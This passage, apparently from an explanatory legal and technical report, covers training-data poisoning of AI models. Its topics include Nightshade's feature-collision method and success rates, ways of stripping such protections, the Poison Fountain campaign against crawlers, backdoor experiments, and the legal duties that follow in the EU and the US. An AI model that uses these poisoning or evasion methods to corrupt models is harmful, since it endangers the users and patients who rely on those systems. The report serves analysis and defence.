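The Directive builds on the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention), which the US and the UK have also joined. Article 4 of the Convention has almost the same list of forbidden acts, and it allows a country to limit the offence to cases of serious harm. The Convention's explanatory report treats both the input of malicious code and the changes the code then makes as data interference. This gives some support to treating poisoned examples the same way, although a virus alters data by running, while a poisoned scan does so only when someone trains a model on it.

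All these offences require the prosecutor to show that the act was unauthorised. This is fairly easy to show for the contractor, who was working on somebody else's data under somebody else's instructions, but much harder for an artist who alters their own pictures before posting them online.

### Has anyone been prosecuted?

As of December 2026, there is no well-known prosecution in the US, the UK or the EU for poisoning a supervised model's training set. There may be one that went largely unnoticed, because a prosecutor might charge the poisoning as ordinary hacking or fraud. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2018) noted that prosecutors often add wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to defraud someone, to CFAA charges. Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, describes the CFAA as one of several statutes that federal prosecutors can use. A contractor who billed the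 company for honest work while sabotaging the scans would be a natural target for a fraud charge.

The closest public dispute may be a civil suit. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was suing a former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company accused him of sabotaging its model training by tampering with code rather than by poisoning data.

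Recent legal writing is mostly about prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a finished AI system through the text it processes. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney returned to the CFAA to examine prompt injection in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* An article in Lawfare argues that prompt injection can be a cyber crime, while Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that the CFAA needs expanding to deal with it. Prompt injection doesn't change the model's parameters, so these arguments leave open when a model is damaged.

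Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had yet ruled on how the CFAA applies to the most advanced AI models. Two months earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. In the contractor's case, the damage is to an AI system, so the order would not clearly apply unless the contractor had also used AI to alter the scans.

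## May people poison their own work to spoil a copier's model?

Artists normally have the right to alter their own pictures before posting them online, unlike the contractor, who altered scans that belonged to someone else. A company that trains on the artists' pictures has chosen to take them. The two best-known tools for altering pictures in this way, Glaze and Nightshade, have together passed 8.8 million downloads, according to the website of LightShed, a research project on defeating such tools.

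### How Nightshade works

Nightshade targets text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to draw what a user describes. The caption serves as the label. An attacker could make a model draw cats when someone asks for dogs by posting pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that this took 500 to 1,000 pictures, and that a filter comparing pictures with captions caught 89% of them.

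Nightshade keeps the honest caption. The program starts from a real picture of a dog and searches for a small change that gives it the features of a cat:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|F(x+\delta)-F(a)\|^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(d(x,\,x+\delta)-p,\; 0\big)$$

Here $F$ computes a picture's features using an image model that anyone can download, $x$ is the dog picture, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $a$ is a picture of a typical cat generated by such a model. The function $d$ estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person, and the second term adds a penalty only when that difference exceeds the limit $p$. The method is feature collision with captions in place of class labels. The effects of real dog pictures on the parameters partly cancel out because the pictures vary so much, whereas the poisoned pictures all shift the model towards the same standard cat.

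The researchers trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 each. The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures, and more than 84% of the time with 200. When 100 poisoned pictures targeted a single word, the model also got the most closely related words wrong 76% of the time, so a user who tried to get round a poisoned "dog" by asking for a "puppy" would usually fail. Attacking 250 words at once, with 100 pictures each, made one model noticeably worse at drawing everything. In an update of 100,000 pictures, that is one poisoned picture for every four clean ones.

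Whether one artist can affect a large model depends on the subject. For the model trained from scratch, a successful attack needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean pictures on related subjects. Every ordinary picture of a dog counteracts an attack on the word "dog", which is associated with about 0.1% of the 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, a common training set. If the 2% figure holds at that scale, spoiling the word would take at least 12,000 poisoned pictures. A rarer subject, such as the artist's own name, should take far fewer.

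### Glaze and unlearnable examples

Glaze deals with a narrower threat, in which someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist to imitate the artist's style. Glaze alters the features that carry style, so the copier's model learns the wrong style. It works only if most of the copier's pictures are protected, and it is not meant to harm the original model. When Shan and colleagues tried to poison an original model with Glaze, they needed 800 pictures, about as many as with false captions.

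"Unlearnable examples", which Huang and co-workers introduced in 2021, are meant to make data useless for training an ordinary classifier. They contain a perturbation that makes the training loss as small as possible. For example, a hospital could add one faint pattern to its "refer" scans and another to its "do not refer" scans before publishing them. A copier's model can get every label right from the patterns alone, so the loss falls almost to zero and the model learns little about tumours. On new scans without the patterns, it does little better than guessing. The protection fails if the copier also has plenty of unaltered scans.

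This method could harm people other than the copier. If the copier splits the altered scans into a training set and a test set, both sets contain the same patterns, so the useless classifier could get an excellent score and the copier could sell it.

### How well the protection lasts

An artist cannot strengthen the protection on a picture that someone has already copied, and the copier can keep the file until someone finds a way to clean it. In tests by Nightshade's inventors, filtering by training loss and comparing pictures with captions each caught only 47% of the poison, and replacing the captions with computer-generated ones reduced the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points.

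*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) got much further because anyone can download the protection tools. A copier can run Nightshade on clean pictures and compare each result with its original. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, a network then learns to reconstruct the perturbation alone, a program flags a new picture if the reconstruction passes a threshold, and the copier subtracts the reconstruction to get a clean version. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms. A company that can clean the marked pictures can use them anyway. This defeats Shan and colleagues' argument that Nightshade would be useful even if companies could detect it, because they would leave the marked pictures out.

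Copiers may not need a special program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". This weakened all six schemes they tested, including Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, though they did not test Glaze or Nightshade. LightShed did badly against Mist in the same study. In over 85% of comparisons, raters preferred pictures from a model trained on unprotected originals to pictures from one trained on LightShed's output. But there were only 15 raters, and they found no reliable difference in quality between pictures from the model trained on unprotected originals and pictures from one trained on Mist-protected images with the protection left in, so it is unclear how much protection Mist gave.

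Protection also varies from picture to picture. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six protection methods, again excluding Glaze and Nightshade, to 300 artworks and trained models to imitate each one. They set a threshold at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. With the same setting for every artwork, 17.8% fell short of that threshold on one measure of style, including almost half of the quarter that was hardest to protect. Choosing a setting for each artwork cut the overall figure to 3.8%. But when the copier first used a strong cleaning method, no setting protected many of the artworks.

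### Campaigns against AI models

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, is meant to damage AI models in general. Its website reads, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Website owners who take part set their servers to recognise AI crawlers and send them text and code from the project's feed, which generates new material for every request.

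Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the feed and checked 322 by hand. They found errors in 68% of those, such as code with its two branches swapped and a sports report about the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. A standard set of filters for code accepted 93.6% of the feed's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. The filters mostly check a file's form, not its correctness. (For text from another anti-AI tool, adding a full stop to each paragraph raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%.) But the code filters belong to a dataset built from code repositories, so the poisoned code would enter that dataset only if someone uploaded it to a repository.

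There is much less evidence that the material has reached any model. Zhang and colleagues searched six monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed. They found none from the one independent site they checked, though they could not count sites that take part without announcing it.

An essay from The Conversation, republished by Stuff (2026), suggests that 250 poisoned documents could compromise the output of a model of any size. That figure comes from an experiment that planted a backdoor, with every poisoned document teaching the same rule, but Poison Fountain's errors are varied, so they may partly cancel out.

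A Reddit group had a more visible success in June. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a while, according to AdNews. The summary probably drew on the posts as search results, in which case the group had not poisoned a training set.

### Is it a crime?

The law on poisoning one's own work is unsettled. The US damage offence depends partly on whether an artist transmits anything to the computer of a company that copies the work. The artist's website sends the picture, although the company's crawler requests it. A prosecutor could compare the artist to someone who posts a virus disguised as a game for people to download. The artist could reply that the picture, unlike a virus, does no damage when opened and has an effect only if a company trains on it. Website owners who use Poison Fountain have a weaker reply, because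 their servers pick out crawlers and send them material that human visitors never see.

If the copier doesn't know about the poison, its decision to scrape the picture probably does not break the chain of causation. In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Britain's House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin, because the user had freely and knowingly injected himself. The unaware copier has made no such informed choice. The copier's own wrongdoing does not necessarily excuse the artist either. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages for a thief injured by a farmhouse owner's shotgun trap. The court relied on the danger to human life, so the case is only a loose guide to damaged software.

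A clear warning on the website would help the artist, since a company that reads it and still trains on the pictures knows the risk. The warning would also be good evidence of what the artist wants. It may persuade companies to leave the pictures alone, which is the aim of an artist protecting a portfolio, but it would defeat a campaign that depends on companies training on the poisoned pictures.

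Glaze and Nightshade also differ in what their use suggests about intent. A model that fails to learn an artist's style is no worse than it was before, so an artist who uses Glaze can plausibly say they intended no damage. An artist who uses Nightshade would have a harder time saying so, because Shan and colleagues describe its purpose as corrupting the model for all its users. The artist could say the damage was only a threat, to be carried out if a company copied the work, but a court could still find intent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacking case, the Supreme Court held that intending to kill a driver who refuses to hand over the car is still intent.

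British law may be harsher on the artist because recklessness is enough. But a company that crawls the whole web has arguably agreed to receive whatever it finds. *Lennon*, which concerned five million emails, suggests that such consent does not cover material sent only to disrupt. That limit seems to apply to Poison Fountain's feed, which has no other use, but not to an altered drawing, which is still for people to look at.

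In practice, an artist who uses Glaze has little to fear, and one who uses Nightshade on a portfolio with a warning runs a small risk, because proving that thirty pictures among billions damaged a model would be very hard. The organisers of a campaign are more exposed, because they have announced an intention to cause damage and an attempt can be a crime even if it fails. People who plant false material in Wikipedia or on someone else's website cannot rely on the right to alter their own work.

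The Stuff essay adds that interfering with a model would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. Those terms bind only people who have accepted them, so an artist with no account has broken no contract. An artist with an account could lose it or face a claim for damages, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. The site hosting the material also has its own rules, though Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against the group behind the rabies story because the posts were clearly satire.

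### Is it right?

One argument for poisoning is that the alternatives are weak. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but Shan and colleagues point out that obeying is voluntary and the owner cannot reliably find out who disobeyed. They hope the risk of poison will push companies to pay for licences. T.J. Thomson, an Australian media researcher, defends poisoning as a response to a violation of artists' "moral rights".

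The Stuff essay goes further and suggests that some poisoning could be justified as civil disobedience even if it is illegal. It compares poisoning to workers' sabotage, such as hotel staff putting salt in the sugar bowls, and quotes the philosopher John Rawls. But Rawls used the term "civil disobedience" for a public act by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Poison Fountain looks more like sabotage because, although it announces itself openly, it works by secretly giving crawlers false pages, and the insider who explained it to the press stayed anonymous.

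The main objection is that poison may harm people who copied nothing. The Stuff essay acknowledges that users trust AI systems too much, so poison could add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the greater danger is to specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. Poison may also fail to affect the worst copiers, since a company determined to use the pictures can try to remove the poison from them.

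This objection is more serious when users cannot see the mistake. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat knows at once that something is wrong. But if a hospital poisoned its published scans to punish copying, and the company trained its classifier on them, a patient with a tumour could not tell that "do not refer" was the wrong answer.

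## What must a company do when it finds that its model is corrupted?

Suppose a hospital reports a missed tumour and the company traces the error to scans that the contractor altered. The classifier is still running in several European hospitals. The company must stop it from putting more patients at risk, warn the hospitals, and report to the authority that supervises medical devices. These duties come mainly from the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which doesn't mention data poisoning. The EU's AI Act does, but its rules for products like the classifier don't apply until August 2028.

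### When the AI Act will apply

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, and software that informs a diagnosis generally needs an outside assessment, so the scan classifier would be high-risk. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that the AI Act's requirements apply in addition to the device rules.

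The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. It also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly, but left medical devices in Section A, where it does.

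The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would separately reform the device rules. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, it would move medical devices to Section B too, where the high-risk requirements would apply to them only if the Commission adopted a further act. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in keeping outside assessments. The Council of the European Union reported earlier in 2026 that Parliament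 was aiming to vote in early 2027.

Even if the reform fails, the company may avoid the new requirements for years. They apply to a system already on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A system counts as on the market once the company has sold the first unit of that type and model, so the company could go on selling identical copies to new hospitals. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include publicly run hospitals, must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

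The Regulation doesn't say whether retraining a poisoned classifier on clean scans, which changes its parameters but not necessarily its architecture, is a significant change of design. If it is, this rule imposes all the new duties on a company that repairs its model after August 2028, but not on one that leaves the model corrupted. The device rules would still require the classifier's maker to act, but a maker of hiring software may not be subject to any similar product law.

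The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit parts of the AI Act, including those on data governance, cybersecurity and corrective action.

### What the Act requires against poisoning

The main provision is Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces. High-risk systems must be able to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. The first kind listed is data poisoning, which the Act describes as trying to manipulate the training data set.

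The company might argue that the contractor was not an unauthorised third party, since it had hired the contractor to edit the scans. A regulator could reply, much as the Fifth Circuit did in *United States v. Thomas*, that permission to do a job doesn't include permission to sabotage it. The company would gain little even if it won this argument, because the sentence on data poisoning doesn't limit who the attacker can be.

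Article 10 requires a provider to manage the origin and preparation of its training, validation and test data, including labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. These requirements cover the contractor's conversion and cropping. They also cover poisoning by deletion, since a training set that has lost most of its scans of a rare disease is no longer representative, even though every remaining file is genuine.

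Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, while the paragraph on accidental faults also requires organisational measures. The omission is strange for data poisoning, because some of the cheapest protections against a dishonest contractor are organisational, such as giving the labels to a different supplier. In practice the gap is probably small, because Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for managing data.

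### Does a successful attack prove a breach?

A successful poisoning probably doesn't, by itself, mean that the provider has broken the Act. Nolte and colleagues don't say this outright, but it seems to follow from their reading of "appropriate". They take the word as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot resist every attack, since developers can't foresee every method and attackers adapt to whatever defences they meet. The Act's rules on risk management also allow some risk to remain if it is acceptable. How much protection a system needs depends on its purpose and on the state of the art. A regulator would have to examine what the company did to prevent the attack.

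The state of the art in finding poison does not demand much of a company. Majority voting, the defence with the strongest guarantee, lowers accuracy so much that a regulator could hardly require it in a program that looks for tumours. A company would have a good legal defence if it had kept its original scans, separated the labels from the images, run a filter and still missed an invisible clean-label attack, but a poor one if it had never compared the contractor's files with the originals and had missed a bright square in the corner of several hundred scans.

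The legal standard may also depend on whether the contractor poisoned the data on purpose. Nolte and colleagues assign deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity requirement and accidents to the robustness requirement. For accidents, a system must be "as resilient as possible". They consider this slightly stricter than the standard for attacks, because a provider has more control over its own faults than over an attacker. The company could therefore face a stricter standard if a faulty cropping program had left the squares than if the contractor had added them deliberately.

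A poisoned model does not necessarily break the rule on accuracy either. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a backdoor hardly changes accuracy on clean inputs, so the declared figure may still be right. Nolte and colleagues add that providers should measure accuracy separately for each group of people they intend the system to be used on. That could expose poison that makes the classifier fail for patients over seventy, but not poison aimed at one person.

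A model that was lawful to sell before the company discovered the poison may be unlawful to sell afterwards, even though its parameters haven't changed. The Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and the required measures against poisoning include responding to it. A company that finds a backdoor and keeps selling the model can't easily claim that its measures are appropriate.

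### Withdrawing the model and reporting harm

Under Article 20 (European Commission, *Article 20*), a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further sales, and a recall takes the system out of use for customers who already have it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities and any outside body that certified the system.

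The Medical Device Regulation already imposes a similar duty to correct, withdraw or recall, so the delay to the AI Act makes little difference to the scan company.

The AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, but for medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* limits these reports to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The company would therefore report a missed tumour only under the device rules. If the contractor had made the classifier fail for patients of one ethnic group, the company might also have to report discrimination under the AI Act. The 2026 amendments kept Article 73's start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so for now the reporting duty seems to apply to no systems.

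The Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident more broadly than the AI Act. The AI Act requires harm that has happened, while the Regulation includes malfunctions that might have led, or might lead, to death or a serious decline in someone's health. The company should therefore probably report a backdoor even if nobody has used it yet. It could argue that a classifier that works for every ordinary scan isn't malfunctioning, but a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable has to report it. Disabling the classifier to protect patients is also reportable, as a "field safety corrective action".

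### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most software and connected hardware on the European market. It exempts products that fall under the Medical Device Regulation, including the scan classifier. It would cover, for example, a poisoned malware detector or a home security camera that learned to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge.

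The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 and cover products sold before that date. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting its product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They include designing products securely and fixing vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

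A backdoor fits the Act's definition of a vulnerability, a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Even if nobody has triggered the backdoor yet, the poisoning could still be a severe incident, since that term covers events capable of harming a product's ability to protect important data or functions. The Act's recitals give the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates. A manufacturer shipping a poisoned model to its customers seems close to that example.

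Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. A manufacturer subject to both laws can therefore prove much of its system's security once for both.

### Altered scans as a data breach

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition therefore covers a contractor's secret changes to patients' scans, even if no data leaks. The GDPR still applies to scans with the names removed if the company has the originals and can match the two.

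The company must notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must usually tell the patients as well. Copying identifiable scans clearly puts patients at risk because the scans reveal their health. Altering scans mainly endangers later patients, who may not be in the training set at all. A patient whose old scan now has a square in the corner loses little, provided that the hospital still has the original for treatment.

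The GDPR refers to a risk to "natural persons", not only to the people whose data the attacker altered, so a regulator could consider later patients too. There is no well-known ruling on this. The company would be wise to notify the authority, and it must keep an internal record of the breach either way. If it was handling the scans on a hospital's behalf, it must tell the hospital, which then decides whether to notify the authority.

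In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring notification only when the risk is high, and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. That change would probably affect cases of alteration more than theft.

### The United States

The US has no general federal counterpart to the AI Act. For the scan classifier, the most important regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats diagnostic software as a medical device. Since 2023, companies seeking FDA clearance for internet-capable devices have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities after sale. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider.

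A manufacturer must tell the FDA if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. It must also report any correction or removal it makes to reduce a risk to health. The FDA uses "recall" for both corrections and removals, so a software update that hospitals install can be a recall even though nobody returns the device. Most recalls are voluntary, though the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

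Consumer protection law applies to what the company tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it could easily bring a case against a company that knows its classifier has a backdoor but still advertises it as reliable. State attorneys general have similar powers. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records, over accuracy claims he considered misleading. The case did not involve poisoning, but it shows that a state can police medical AI without a special AI law.

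American privacy law is less suited to altered data. The federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, define a breach as the impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information. This clearly covers theft but doesn't mention alteration, although a regulator could call the contractor's sabotage an impermissible use. State breach laws vary, but most apply only when someone acquires or accesses data without authorisation. If the contractor had permission to open the scans and only altered them, notification may therefore be required in Europe but not in many American states.

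### The company's first weeks

If the company sells in both markets, it has several deadlines to meet at once:

| What the company has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU: breach of personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| EU: serious incident with a medical device | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health |
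| EU: corrective action on devices in use | Before the action starts, unless it is urgent |
| US: death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days after becoming aware; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| US: correction or removal | 10 working days after starting it |

The 15-day period can begin before the company has proved that anyone poisoned the model. The company must report as soon as a link between the classifier and the patient's harm is reasonably possible, and it can send an incomplete report and add to it later. One missed tumour does not show an attack, since every classifier misses some. But if the company kept its training data, a tracing program like the one by Shan and colleagues may find the responsible scans within hours.

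The company should make exact copies of the model, the training set and the access logs before anyone deletes the bad scans or retrains the model. Both the device rules and the AI Act forbid a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has told the authorities first. The company can still disable the classifier in the hospitals while leaving the copies untouched, and radiologists can go back to reading every scan themselves.

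The hospitals have duties too. Once the AI Act applies, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider "immediately". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours.

During the first week, the company has to send the hospitals a safety notice and decide how much to put in it. If the notice describes the trigger, hospitals can search their stored scans for it and find patients whose scans the model may have misread. But anyone else who reads the notice could use the trigger on a copy of the model that is still running. It is safer to disable every copy before describing the trigger to the hospitals.

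Targeted poisoning is worse in this respect because there may be no mark to look for. Unless the company can identify whose scan the contractor was targeting, the hospitals may need a radiologist to re-read every scan that the classifier marked "do not refer".

By the third or fourth week, the company may have a new model, trained on scans that someone else has converted from the originals, but it may need approval before releasing it. In Europe, the outside body that certified the classifier may have to approve the change. In the US, the new version may need fresh FDA clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the change falls within a plan for future changes that the FDA has already authorised. The hospitals have to manage without the classifier until the new version is released.

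## Who pays for the harm a corrupted model does?

The classifier returns "do not refer" for a patient with a tumour, the hospital sends the patient home, and seven months pass before another doctor finds the cancer. The patient could claim against the contractor, the company, the hospital or whoever supplied the scans. The contractor would probably be liable in most countries for deliberately tampering with the scans. But one person is unlikely to have enough money to cover years of care and lost earnings, so the patient's lawyer will concentrate on the company.

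### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they took every care. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text gave 9 December, which was corrected in May 2026). Older products stay under a 1985 directive. Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that it used to be disputable whether software was a product.

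Under the new Directive, software is a product whether the hospital installs it or uses it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, which helps the data supplier. But the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and a component is any item, tangible or intangible, that is part of a product or connected to it. The patient could argue that the training set meets this definition. The supplier would answer that scans are information and that the finished model contains parameters, not scans. The Directive does not settle whether a training set is a component.

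The contractor is probably outside the Directive, because converting files is a service. The hospital counts as a manufacturer only if it built its own classifier or substantially modified the company's, for example by retraining it without the company's consent. Otherwise the patient has to use ordinary national law and show that the hospital was at fault. That would be easy if the hospital had ignored the company's safety notice, and hard if it had followed the instructions.

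The Directive works through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. In August, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), from the law firm Reed Smith, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and reported no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky. By late November, neither Austria nor Bulgaria had sent a bill to parliament, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* from Wolf Theiss, another law firm. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company, though they may have a claim against the state for the delay.

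### When is a poisoned classifier defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A backdoor is almost certainly a defect, though one missed tumour doesn't prove that a model is defective. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. According to the Directive's recitals (its explanatory paragraphs), a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. A warning in the manual that the model might contain undiscovered poison would not help the company.

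Later patients may find it easier than the first to prove a defect. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of the classifier has the same parameters, so proof of a backdoor in one hospital's copy should be enough to show that the other copies are defective.

The contractor's crime does not reduce what the company owes the patient. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when the defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which fits a stranger who puts the bright square on the patient's scan. The rule also applies when a hospital radiologist missed a tumour they should have noticed.

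Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails here because the contractor altered the scans before training. It would also fail if users' corrections had poisoned the model after the sale, as long as the company controlled the retraining.

### Evidence and presumptions

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive helps in several ways. A patient with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the training set and the access logs. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the evidence is hard to interpret, as a hundred thousand image files would be, the court can also require the company to present it in an understandable form.

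National disclosure rules will differ. According to the law firm Covington (2025), Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits orders to evidence that already exists. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so it gives the patient no right to see the contractor's laptop.

The court presumes that the classifier was defective in any of these situations:

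- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the classifier broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act's requirement to guard against poisoning should count once it applies.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a missed tumour is rarely as clear as that.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect. In complex cases, if the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court presumes it once the patient shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning and innovative medical devices as sources of such difficulty, and exempt patients from having to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any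 of these presumptions.

### Could anyone have discovered the poison?

The company's strongest argument may be the development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the company's engineers knew of it. The relevant period can extend past the date of sale, because it includes the time when the product is within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still send updates remains in control. A detection method published a year after a classifier is sold could therefore count against the company.

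The company only has to be able to discover the defect, which is easier than removing all the poison. A filter that finds half the altered scans leaves a usable backdoor in the model but gives the company ample warning of the defect. The table compares the defence with the detection methods described earlier.

| What the attacker did | How someone could discover it | Prospects of the defence |
|---|---|---|
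| Added a bright square and changed the labels | Looking at the scans | Very poor |
| Deleted scans of a rare disease | Comparing the lists of files sent and returned | Very poor |
| Made invisible changes, and the company kept the originals | Repeating the conversion and comparing pixels | Poor |
| Made invisible changes, and no originals exist | Filters such as SAGE, which did well in some photograph tests but is untested on medical scans | Uncertain |
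| Designed invisible changes to pass known filters, and no originals exist | No reliable method | Best |

SAGE also needs a couple of confirmed poisons to start from, so a company that suspects nothing may never be able to use it.

Even in the last row, the defence may fail because the general danger is well known. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when suppliers knew that some blood was infected but had no test for it. The English court held that the equivalent defence in the 1985 directive does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can tell which bags are infected. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded. Researchers have published poisoning attacks for about twenty years, so a court that followed these cases would probably reject the defence for every row of the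 table.

The Directive lets member states exclude the defence. Covington lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, sometimes with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft leaves it out.

### Negligence in the United States

An American patient would probably sue for negligence, and would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts have not settled how carefully a developer must check its training data, and following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most of the industry did without them.

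Judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

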